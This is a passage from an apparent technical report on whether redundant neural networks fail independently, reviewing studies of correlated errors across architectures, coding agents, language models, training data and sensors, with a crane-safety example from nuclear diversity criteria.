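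A larger and more recent study, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), compared two convolutional networks, two transformers and two foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on very broad collections of data. All six were trained on the same 4,523 brain scans and tested on the same 1,600. Each got between 71 and 88 test scans wrong, and 52 of those scans were the same for all six. If the networks' errors were independent, the expected number of scans that all six got wrong would be practically zero.

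The published pairwise results also show whether it helps to combine a convolutional network with a transformer:

| Pair | Scans that both got wrong |
|---|---|
| The two convolutional networks | 61 |
| The two transformers | 65 |
| One of each (four possible pairs) | 60, 62, 67 and 67 |

Training settings mattered about as much as architecture. Altering the batch size (the number of images a network processes before adjusting its weights) and the scaling of pixel values for one of the convolutional networks changed whether it was right on 39 scans. Only one of the 15 possible swaps between the six networks changed the outcome on more scans.

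At least some of the errors that all six networks shared seem to reflect a systematic difference between the training and test scans, which a new architecture would not remove. The researchers trained a small program to combine the networks' outputs. When they fitted it on some of the test scans and tried it on the rest, it made only 40 errors, so it must have correctly classified at least 12 of the 52 scans that every network had got wrong. When they fitted it on scans held back from the training folder, it gave no significant improvement. Wrong labels may account for other shared errors, since the collection contains ten pairs of near-identical scans with conflicting labels.

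Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, went further by including methods other than neural networks. Their ten models included convolutional networks and a transformer, as well as two older methods that don't use artificial neurons, a support vector machine and a random forest. The models classified land cover in an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths for each pixel. Each model had the same training area and number of tuning attempts. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels in all five repetitions, which used different random seeds.

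In one of those repetitions, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and in 83% of the wrong answers on those pixels, they mistook one particular class for another. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the recorded wavelengths do not separate the two classes well enough. If so, choosing a different model would not help much. However, this is only one scene, and five of the models were given smaller image patches than their designers intended, three of them much smaller. The models' errors also overlapped only partly, with an average overlap between two models of 0.471, where 1 would mean identical errors.

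The best evidence for changing the architecture comes from Choi and colleagues. They trained two designs, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50, from random weights, eight times each. Scores from two networks of the same design were more closely correlated than scores from two networks of different designs. The difference in correlation was 0.133 when the networks outlined a chamber of the heart and 0.317 when they outlined a structure in the eye. Pretraining cannot explain this benefit, because there was none. Both designs are convolutional, though, so the experiment doesn't show any special advantage in switching to a transformer.

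Pretrained networks were still far from independent despite this benefit. Choi and colleagues counted scores in the bottom third as failures and estimated that a group of four different networks was worth an average of 1.56 to 2.92 independent ones, depending on the task. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found much the same with 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The correctness of two models' answers had an average correlation of 0.67 if the models came from the same family and 0.53 if they came from different families. All 17 together were worth fewer than three independent voters. Models of one family usually share a developer and much of their training data as well as an architecture, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of changing the architecture alone.

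### Which design criterion do two networks meet?

A convolutional network and a transformer could count either as "different approaches within a technology" or only as "different architectures". The choice matters because the 2010 worksheet gives the first twice the weight of the second.

Convolutional networks and transformers could count as "different approaches" because they process a picture differently. Preckshot's example is an AC instrument and a DC one, which are both electronic and may measure the same thing but handle the signal in different ways. The 2010 report similarly treats a microprocessor and a programmable logic chip as different approaches, although both are digital. The difference between filters that each cover one small area and attention that covers the whole picture is arguably at least as large. A transformer could conceivably recognise a half-hidden worker from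 the surroundings when a convolutional network detects only a grey shape.

On the other side, Preckshot's definition of architecture as the "arrangement and connection of components" fits the layers of a network very well, but this is weak evidence because Preckshot had hardware in mind. A better argument is that both networks get their behaviour from training. Preckshot conceded that the case for design diversity is weaker when different designs use similar elements or approaches, and these networks share training, the approach that produces most of the errors.

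The second reading is better. Two architectures should count only as "different architectures", even if one is a convolutional network and the other a transformer, because the experiments show some benefit from changing the design but no particular benefit from mixing these two types. A large experiment in which mixed pairs shared far fewer errors than matched pairs would be a good reason to change this classification.

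"Different approaches" would then apply to a network and a program whose rules a person wrote. In the waste store, such a program might compare each picture with a photograph of the empty floor and stop the crane if a large area had changed. Shadows would no doubt cause false alarms, but the program could detect a crouching worker without needing example pictures of one. The light beam would still meet the top criterion, "different technologies".

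Even that criterion can mislead. If a manufacturer built the crane network's weights into the circuits of an analogue chip and paired it with the digital original, the pair would get the highest credit for design because one half is analogue and the other digital. But apart from small inaccuracies in the analogue circuits, both halves would compute the same function, so both would miss the crouching worker.

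## Teams, training data and labels

Preckshot's four criteria for human diversity, which the 2010 report calls life-cycle diversity, are based on the hope that different people make different mistakes. Different companies rank highest. Different managers rank above different engineers because managers control the money and the working culture, and a badly run project can waste the benefit of having different people. If two companies that never spoke to each other trained the crane's networks, the pair would meet the top criterion.

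Preckshot already had doubts about that hope, and cited "very sparse" data from an experiment published in 1986, which suggested that programmers who work to the same requirements too often make similar mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program, which had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification, in one programming language, and were told not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the acceptance test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs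 on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 values that each produced for each input with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

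Working at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them, although chance alone would have produced less than one such coincidence. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

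Critics objected that students are not professional developers. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, objects that the launch program combines many intermediate results with the logical operation OR, which hides a wrong value whenever another value is true. Errors in different programs therefore tend to appear on the same inputs, even if the errors are unrelated. In this respect the launch program may be close to a worst case.

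Later experiments with stricter quality control gave better results. Bishop reports that in a NASA experiment, groups of three programs with majority voting failed on average about four times less often than a single program. In a later experiment with flight-control software, they failed about 13 times less often.

In one project in the review, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. The teams had experienced programmers and good quality control, and a comparison of the finished programs found no design faults. Every fault it did find came from a gap or an ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults occurred in only one program, because the programmers had interpreted the text differently, but two occurred in two programs. All three teams had worked from the same requirements, so putting them in different countries could not remove that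 source of error.

### The same experiment with coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and test programs from written instructions, have made this kind of experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected by chance. A single program with 10,469 failures accounts for most of the coincidences expected by chance, which makes the excess look modest beside the one from 1986. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, against 2.7 expected by chance.

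The programs had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many made the most common mistake, computing the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This mistake occurred across agents, models and languages. Changing the agent made identical failures slightly less common. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%) and 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%).

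Majority voting helped more, at least on average. Single programs averaged 387 failures and trios 131, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. However, one very bad program raised the single-program average, and the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. The trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed the unusual faults but didn't help when two members of a trio shared the circle mistake.

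Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks. They used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three ways of wording the request. Pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict in 65.9% of cases on ordinary test inputs and 71.8% on extreme inputs. The average program solved its problem completely with probability 0.88. Voting among three programs raised this to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. The improvement from voting among five was a little under half of what independent failures would have given.

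| Programs in a vote of three | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All in one language | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% |
| All from one wording of the request | 41% |
| From at least two wordings | 44% |

Using a different model was therefore the most useful change, which somewhat supports Preckshot's preference for different companies over different languages. But Nogueira and colleagues also read many of the faulty programs, and their findings suggest that counting coincident failures can overstate diversity. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, instead of the layout of the values in it. Slightly different tests could have made them fail together.

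### What two companies can still share

All these experiments compare programs that people or agents wrote to a specification. Neural networks learn their rules from examples, and many of the people who chose and labelled those examples may not work for either of the companies selling the networks.

The labelled photographs define what a network should do, much as the written requirements did for the three reactor programs. Suppose the crane's two suppliers pay different outside firms to label their pictures. This follows the same logic as Preckshot's suggestion that different staff should calibrate the redundant parts of a protection system, so that one person's systematic error does not enter them all. But if both firms work from instructions to mark a person only where a head is visible, both will label a crouching worker with a hidden head as "clear", and both networks will learn to give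 that answer.

A teacher model can have the same effect. If a third company's network labels the photographs for both suppliers, both will train on the same wrong labels wherever it makes a mistake. The suppliers' networks may also start from the same pretrained weights, which have a strong influence if the developers leave them frozen, as in the medical experiments by Choi and colleagues.

Two companies that keep adjusting their networks until both pass the same public benchmark will tend to remove the same faults and leave the same ones. The benchmark may also be wrong. Bishop reports that a later check, which compared the reactor programs again, revealed a common fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test. "Different testers" ranks last under human diversity. For networks, it could deserve a higher rank if the testers also collect their own test pictures, but it is worth very little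 if they download the same benchmark.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that independence should be measured for each pair of organizations instead of inferred from who employs whom. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, defines independence by separate technical staff, management and finance, but two organizations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model or train on the same public data. Shared data also weakens security. Ghanem cites research showing that an attacker can tamper with web-scale training collections at modest cost, and one such attack could reach every network trained on the collection. Ghanem concedes that nobody has directly measured whether AI systems from a common source fail together when they write, defend and test the same software, which is the article's central claim.

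### Agreement between companies' models

The largest comparison of different developers' products is of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% expected from random choice.

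They then estimated how much developer, architecture and accuracy each contributed to agreement. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. Sharing a base architecture, which was known only for the larger leaderboard, raised it by 7.6 points. Models on that leaderboard that shared neither still agreed roughly 40% of the time, about three times the chance level. Using models from different developers therefore removes only a small part of the agreement.

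On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often, roughly six times the effect of a shared developer. This is a problem for anyone who wants two networks that are both excellent and different. But part of the effect may come from mistakes in the answer key, because where the key is wrong, two good models that both choose the right answer are counted as agreeing on a wrong one. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programs, where the stronger models had more distinctive failures, perhaps because they avoided the simple errors that weaker models shared. It is too early to say that better networks always fail more alike.

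A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An analyst who relied on company names would have given this pair the highest credit for human diversity.

These percentages do not show how often two models are wrong together, which is what matters for the crane. Each network there can only answer "person" or "clear", so two wrong answers are always the same. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gives a more direct measure for five models on 500 calculation problems. The correlation between two models' correctness ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. The average correlation between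 different judges' errors was 0.24, but it was 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges made from the same pretrained base with different random seeds. Being in the same model family had no consistent effect, so recording the actual base is more useful than recording the name of the product line.

### Photographs from a different source

Experiments with images point to training data as the most promising difference. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 networks on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They paired one standard convolutional network with others of similar accuracy and counted the pictures that only one of the two got right. The count was lowest when the networks differed only in their random starting weights. It rose when they differed in training settings, rose again for architecture and for training objective,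 and was highest when the training data came from somewhere else. (The training objective is the quantity that training tries to improve. One network might learn to predict labels that people assigned, and another to recognise two altered copies of a picture as a match.)

In the best pair, the networks had accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5% separately and 83.4% together. In another pair, the network trained on separately collected data did better on man-made objects, while the standard one did better on nature. A designer would want this kind of difference because each network covers some of the other's weak points. The pairs whose mistakes differed most tended to differ in both data and objective, so the comparison does not fully separate their effects.

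Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, give a reason to doubt that changing the training objective makes networks err differently. They tested 52 networks on 17 sets of unusual pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Most of the networks made similar errors, whether or not they had learned from labels. One group that learned without labels coped unusually well with certain distortions, but networks trained with labels did just as well once their training included the same kinds of altered pictures, so the advantage came from the pictures rather than the objective.

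Changing the model but keeping the training data always seems to leave some dependence between the models' errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), different models trained on the same data had positively correlated errors in every comparison, across image, text and tabular data.

### The missing criteria and their proof

The nuclear lists need a new attribute for training provenance, with separate criteria for the sources of data and labels, the pretrained base and the teacher model. Training objective belongs on the list too, though the evidence for it is weaker. Experiments with networks support including data and the pretrained base. The support for including labels and teachers comes mostly from the reasoning above and the old experiments with faulty requirements, so better evidence could well change the importance assigned to them.

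| Missing criterion | What two separate companies might share | Document that would show a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Photographs from one public collection | A list of every training picture with its origin, date and digital fingerprint, and a search for near-copies across both lists |
| Source of labels | One labelling firm, or two firms with the same instructions | The labelling contracts and instructions, and a log of who labelled each picture |
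| Pretrained base | The same downloaded weights, or two bases made from the same pictures | The fingerprint of the starting weights, the training log, and the base supplier's own list of data |
| Teacher model | One network that produced labels or artificial pictures for both | A register of every model whose output entered the training data |
| Training objective | The same rule for scoring errors | The training code and settings, including the code that alters the pictures |

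A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical fingerprints, but resizing a photograph changes its fingerprint completely, so the analyst also needs to search for near-copies.

Some of these documents will be hard to get. A developer can show what it used more easily than it can show that it used nothing else. Suppliers of pretrained weights may refuse to list their data or may have kept no list. Ghanem suggests planting recognisable test items in public sources to find out which models were trained on them, though this works only for models trained afterwards. Where the records are incomplete, the analyst should assume a common origin.

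Even complete records can make two training sets look more different than they are. Two companies could photograph the waste store with different cameras in different months and have no picture in common. But if both sent their photographers on ordinary weekday shifts, when everybody was walking about, neither set would contain a crouching worker. The analyst should therefore compare the plans for collecting the photographs as well as the files. Differences in the records are a reason to expect the two networks to fail differently, but only testing the pair can confirm it.

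### When separate data makes the networks worse

Preckshot warned that a company with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee diversity but also "many fundamental errors". The same trade-off applies to training data. Good photographs of people in a radioactive waste store are scarce, and the easiest way to get two separate sets is to split one in half, which leaves fewer photographs in each.

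Suppose, with invented figures, that two networks trained on all the photographs each miss 1% of workers, and that both miss the same 0.4%. Two fifths of each network's misses then coincide with the other's. With half the photographs each, the networks might each miss 3% of workers, with perhaps only a sixth of those misses coinciding. The pair would be more diverse, but the share of workers missed by both would rise from 0.4% to 0.5%.

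Training networks on different data does not always make their combination more accurate. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on parts of a dataset were less accurate, and combining them gave no better accuracy than one network trained on the whole. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) found that networks pretrained on different data were about equally accurate and made quite different mistakes, but combining them was not significantly better than combining two with the same pretraining.

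The coding experiments also show that high quality can make up for a lack of diversity. In the work by Ron and colleagues, 11 programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, passed the acceptance test, and all 11 then ran a million cases without a failure. Any three of them would have done at least as well as three programs from a mix of agents. Similarly, in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the most reliable pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, while the better model in that pair had 0.98 on its own. However, a designer can only learn which model is best by testing, and the tests may omit the case that matters.

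A less accurate partner can still be useful if its data are new. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a network with an accuracy of 80.9% with one at 75.5%, trained on different data with a different objective, and the pair reached 84.9%. The case for a weaker partner is even stronger for the crane, which stops if either network detects a person, so adding a second network cannot make the system miss more people. The second network can cause more false stops, however, and operators who lose an hour a day to them might be tempted to disconnect it.

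So the second company should collect its own photographs instead of taking half of an existing set, and it should collect as many as the first company did, with the same care. Bishop says much the same about programs, that diversity doesn't replace careful quality control and a critical system needs both. If there is only enough money for one good set, both networks should probably train on all of it, with the light beam as the backup.

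## Sensors and functions

The light beam across the doorway of the waste store reacts when a body blocks it, whether the worker is upright or crouching and whatever the worker is wearing, and it does not depend on anyone's photographs. The nuclear lists credit this kind of backup under signal diversity, which means measuring different things, and functional diversity, which means doing different jobs. These two attributes probably transfer best to neural networks.

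The NRC's 2010 report gives a reason to expect this. It credits only two of its seven attributes, signal and function, with protecting against flawed requirements. Two programs that respond to different quantities need different requirements, so a single mistake in a requirements document is less likely to affect both. Similarly, a network that takes radar echoes as input can't be trained on the photographs that caused errors in its partner.

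### Measuring something else

Preckshot's top signal criterion is the use of different quantities sensed by different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux. In a boiling water reactor, a pulse of pressure collapses some steam bubbles in the core. The water that replaces them slows neutrons better than steam does, which speeds up the chain reaction and raises the neutron flux. A pressure sensor and a neutron detector can therefore each reveal the event if the other fails.

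The second criterion is measuring different quantities using the same physical effect. Differential-pressure sensors, which respond to the difference in pressure between two points, can measure both pressure and water level, but a defect in that type of sensor can make both readings wrong. The third is using a second set of similar sensors to measure the same quantity, such as four more water level sensors to back up the first four.

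The crane could have similar choices of sensor. A camera records light from a scene. Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes, and a change in an echo's frequency gives the object's speed. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a map of distances.

A camera and a radar meet the top criterion. Grey overalls on a grey floor may give a camera almost no contrast, but the colour of the cloth does not affect a radar echo. A steel container can return an echo strong enough to drown out that of a person beside it, while the camera has a clear view of the person. An input that is hard for one sensor therefore need not be hard for the other, whereas two networks that differ only in architecture receive the same picture.

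Camera and lidar are harder to classify. A camera records brightness, while lidar measures distance using its own light, so it works in the dark. But both need light to cross the room, and dust or fog scatters it. The pair should probably get the top criterion in clean air and only the second wherever dust, smoke or fog could be part of the event.

| Criterion | Reactor example | Nearest equivalent for two networks | Shared failure that can remain |
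|---|---|---|---|
| Signal: different quantities, different effects | Pressure and neutron flux | One network reads a camera, the other a radar | A posture missing from both sets of training data |
| Signal: different quantities, same effect | Pressure and water level from differential-pressure sensors | One network reads a lidar's distances, the other the strength of its reflections | Dust that scatters the laser |
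| Signal: same quantity, second set of similar sensors | Four more water level sensors | Each network has its own camera | A wrong rule that both networks learned |
| Function: different underlying mechanism | Control rods and dissolved boron | One network cuts the crane's power, the other locks the door when the crane moves | A power cut that disables both computers |
| Function: different purpose, control logic or means of actuation | Routine control of the rods and their emergency insertion | One network looks for people, the other measures free floor | An obstacle outside the view of a sensor that both use |
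| Function: different response time | A secondary system that acts if the condition persists | A slow monitor behind a fast detector | An accident that is over before the monitor reacts |

### Doing a different job

Control rods and dissolved boron both absorb neutrons, but they reach the core in different ways, so a jammed rod does not stop a pump from injecting boron. Preckshot considers two systems functionally diverse if they perform different physical functions, even when their effects on safety overlap. For example, a cooling system and a system that injects borated water have different purposes, but the injected water also does some cooling.

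One of the crane's networks could detect people while the other measured how much of the floor ahead was free. The second network would only have to register a crouching worker as something covering the floor, without recognising them as a person.

Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart indoors by placing a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of it. The image network often classified the whole panel as a bed. This was a serious mistake because the cart was supposed to slow down for vehicles and people. It would not matter for a function that only measures free space, which should stop the cart for a bed as well as a car.

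Measuring free space should count as a different purpose, the middle criterion, and not as a different mechanism, because both networks stop the crane by cutting its power. A practical drawback is that the free-space function must ignore the container the crane is about to lift, and might then also ignore a worker standing against that container.

Some differences in function are only apparent. Engineers used to give credit for "aspect" diversity, in which one relay circuit trips the reactor when it loses power and another when it receives power. Preckshot reports that this was less effective than people had supposed, and that a digital system can achieve it with a single instruction that turns yes into no. Two networks differ in much the same trivial way if one learns to report "person" and the other "clear" from the same labels. To differ in function from a person detector, a free-space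 network needs labels that mark the floor itself, or a sensor that measures distance directly.

A difference in response time ranks last. The fast detector might process each picture separately, while a slower monitor flags anything that has stayed on the floor for ten seconds. If the detector keeps missing a worker who is kneeling to repair something, the monitor could still catch the worker. But a crane moving at half a metre per second travels five metres in ten seconds, so the monitor is useful only if the worker is there well before the crane arrives.

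Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, describe a monitor with authority over the network that watches for danger from outside and stops the system or substitutes a safe output. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, they argue, developers can treat the network as unrelated to safety and apply the strict safety requirements to the monitor instead. Developers must first look for and remove common causes of failure and ways in which one part's failure could cause the other to fail. The NRC found a similar arrangement on railways, where a checking system with a substantially different function runs in parallel with the safety-critical one.

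The golf cart had such a monitor. Its lidar was meant to find obstacles in the camera's blind spot and apply the brakes. In the indoor tests, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly, and the testers had to move the obstacle before the lidar could detect it. Even then, the recorded data suggested that the cart should have braked much earlier. A different sensor with a different function is of little use if it fails in the area it is supposed to cover. The fully virtual simulation had not shown this problem with the blind spot, which appeared only in testing with real equipment.

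### Two networks and two inputs

Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, separates the benefit of a second network from that of a second input. The system fails only if both outputs are wrong, as with the crane. The calculation uses these quantities:

- *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the error rates of the two networks, with the first at least as accurate as the second.
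- α is the share of the first network's errors that the second network repeats on the same input.
- β is the probability that the first network is wrong about a second input, given that it was wrong about the first. Two cameras at different angles could supply the inputs.

Two networks with one input fail together at the rate α*f*₁, and one network with two inputs fails at the rate β*f*₁. For two networks with an input each, the failure rate is

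*f*₁ × [βα + (1 − β)(*f*₂ − α*f*₁)/(1 − *f*₁)].

The first term in the brackets covers second inputs that the first network would also have got wrong. The second network gets a share α of those wrong. The other term covers second inputs that the first network would have got right, where the second network's error rate is lower.

With values from Machida's numerical examples (a 20% error rate for each network, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4), both outputs are wrong 10% of the time for two networks with one camera, 8% for one network with two cameras, and 5.5% for two networks with two cameras. Fully independent failures would give 4%. The shorter formula at the end of the derivation gives 6% for two networks with two cameras because it omits a factor.

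The 5.5% is probably optimistic. If the first network would have got the second input right, the formula treats that input as ordinary. But if a worker is half hidden behind a container, a second camera may well show the worker half hidden too, and the second network could find that view unusually hard.

The formula also doesn't apply directly to a camera and a radar, because β requires one network that can read both inputs. For that pair, the analyst needs to know how often the radar network misses a worker the camera network has missed. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise say that judging the cart's camera and lidar would require a detailed analysis of how their failures are correlated. The cart tests are a reason for caution about such pairs, but they don't provide a joint failure rate.

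### Why a second camera changes so little

Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, tested a simple form of input diversity in which one convolutional network classified each test picture and three altered copies of it: one shifted by two pixels, one rotated by 20 degrees and one with added noise. Other tests left the picture unaltered and added different networks or older methods. The table shows how many pictures every version got wrong.

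| Added to one convolutional network and the original picture | Handwritten digits (10,000) | All traffic signs (2,520) | Stop signs (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 109 | 130 | 3 |
| Three altered copies of the picture | 43 | 87 | 3 |
| Two networks with other architectures | 29 | 64 | 0 |
| A random forest and a support vector machine | 66 | 86 | 1 |

The altered copies helped a lot overall, and they helped more than the two older methods with digits. But they didn't help with the three misread stop signs, which the network misclassified in all four versions. One of the other networks, which had no convolutional layers, classified all 45 stop signs correctly, although it made almost twice as many errors as the first network across all the traffic signs. The altered copies also caused many disagreements, and only 13 of the 45 stop signs were classified correctly in all four versions.

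Altered copies of a picture contain no new information, so a real second camera should do better. It could show what is behind a container or keep working when dirt covers the first lens. But if both cameras feed the same network, a faulty rule that classifies a crouching worker as a sack applies to both pictures. The rule may fail from only one angle, but adding a camera does not correct it.

The 2010 worksheet would still give the second camera 14.5 points. It gives each criterion a weight based on its rank within its attribute, here 0.167, and each attribute a weight based on how often the surveyed designs used it, which is 0.867 for signal diversity. The points are the product of the two weights, multiplied by 100. The proposed pass mark is 271, the average score of the surveyed designs, so the second camera provides about a twentieth of the points needed to pass. A camera paired with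 a radar would earn 43 points for the top signal criterion.

The low score is about right for protection against dirt and broken lenses, but too high for protection against learned errors. In Preckshot's example, the second set of water level sensors drives "a diverse design of protective equipment", so the equipment differs as well as the sensors. Two cameras connected to copies of one network lack this additional difference.

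A designer with three different sensors might also consider a majority vote, so that a false alarm from one sensor doesn't stop the crane. But a vote can do worse than the best sensor alone. Machida calculated that a vote among the convolutional network, the random forest and the support vector machine would fail on 1.93% of the digits, compared with 1.09% for the convolutional network alone. Two weak methods that make the same mistakes can outvote a strong one, and a radar and a lidar could outvote a camera network in the same way.

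### What different sensors can still share

Bad conditions can affect several sensors at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera network and a lidar network each miss 0.1% of workers in clean air and 50% in dust, and that the air is dusty 1% of the time. Each network then misses about 0.6% of workers on average. Even if their misses are independent within each condition, both networks miss the same 0.25% of workers. Multiplying the two averages would give 0.0036%, about 70 times too low. Dust affects radar much less, although heavy rain can weaken radar signals outdoors.

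Labels can make two sensors dependent on each other even if they have nothing else in common. People find it hard to recognise objects in a cloud of lidar points, so a developer may label the camera pictures and have a program copy the labels to the matching points. If a worker is invisible in a dark picture, the program marks that worker's points as background. The lidar measured the worker correctly, but its network learns to ignore the shape. The data preparation has given both sensors the same error, much as Ditto feared in 1979 for neutron flux and coolant temperature. The developer could avoid this by labelling the lidar data separately or by recording where each worker stood.

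Many designs feed all the sensors into one network, which is called fusion. This may well improve average accuracy, since the network can combine a faint outline with a faint echo. But as with a shared feature extractor, one error can suppress the evidence from every sensor. Preckshot's definition of signal diversity requires that any one of the measured quantities can reveal the problem "even if the other parameters fail to be sensed correctly". A fused network may have learned to rely almost entirely on the camera because the training pictures were good. The analyst can check for this by blanking out each sensor in turn, but fully separating the sensors requires two networks, each with its own connection to the switch that stops the crane.

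The golf cart's two channels were partly separated. The cart gave the lidar's distances more weight than the stereo camera's only when the image network had detected a vehicle, so the use of one sensor depended on the other. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that an image network may happen to detect a class of obstacles that the lidar misses, then lose that ability when developers retrain it for better average accuracy. The two channels would then have a common failure that they didn't have before, even though the lidar hadn't changed. The project did not observe this, but its results gave no reason to rule it out.

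Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that three or more learned components with different inputs or designs might need no further protection against failing together, because ISO 26262, a car-industry standard, treats a combination of three or more independent faults as safe. This reasoning holds only if the faults are independent, and dust, copied labels or fused networks could each make them dependent.

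Rare cases are the hardest problem, because developers often record all the sensors at the same time. If a camera, a radar and a lidar record the same month in the waste store and nobody crouches, none of the three networks has an example of a crouching person to learn from. A lidar network trained on upright people might dismiss a low shape just as the camera network does. Different sensors still help, because a crouching person may resemble a training example in one sensor's data and not in another's, but this depends on luck. A free-space function is a better defence, because it can stop the crane for an object that nobody has labelled.

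## Measuring how often two networks fail together

An engineer can test whether a camera network and a radar network miss the same people by running both on the same scenes and counting the people that both miss. Any diversity score needs checking against such counts. If pairs with high scores fail together about as often as pairs with low scores, the score does not predict how well a pair protects against shared failures, even if its categories seem sensible.

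The rate at which two networks fail together is usually compared with the rate expected if their failures were independent, which is one network's failure rate multiplied by the other's. Work on conventional software in the 1980s explains why two developers should not expect to achieve that rate just by working separately.

### Easy inputs and hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, imagined the whole population of programs that people might write to one specification. For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the share of those programs that fail on it. Later writers call θ the difficulty of the input. If an engineer picks two programs at random, and neither choice affects the other, both fail on input *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in service gives

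P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the rate for independent failures. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It is zero if all inputs are equally hard and positive otherwise.

Suppose that 90% of the scenes in the waste store are easy, and a network misses the worker in 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and it misses the worker in 41% of those. Its average miss rate is 5% (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41). Two such networks both miss the worker in about 1.7% of scenes (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²), compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. This can happen even if the two developers shared nothing, because 82% of the first network's misses are in hard scenes, where the second network also misses the worker 41% of the time.

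Programs with a low average failure rate can still fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small worked example in which programs fail on 0.58% of demands on average. Pairs of them fail together on 0.37% of demands, about 110 times the rate for independent failures, because all the failures occur on the same 1% of demands.

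Extra networks help less than one might hope. With the waste store figures, a third network would reduce the rate of joint misses from 1.7% to 0.7%, and each further one would leave about 41% of the remaining misses. Eckhardt and Lee made a similar calculation for majority voting with programs that each failed on about one input in 5,000. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system below one failure in a billion, but in their model it took seventeen. They also found that extra programs make a majority vote worse on any input that most programs in the population get wrong. The crane does not have this last problem because either network can stop it.

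Inputs missing from shared training data are an extreme case of hard inputs. If none of the photographs shows a crouching worker, θ for a crouching worker may be close to 1 for every network trained on them, and ten such networks would be little better than one.

For conventional software, θ is mostly a theoretical quantity. Littlewood and colleagues note that estimating it for even one input would take many independently written programs, which a real project is unlikely to have. Networks are much easier to repeat. A developer can train the same design 20 times from different random weights, run all 20 networks on the test pictures, and count how many miss each worker. Training a second copy is pointless if nearly all of them miss the same worker, but would probably help if only three of the 20 do.

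### What counts as a different method

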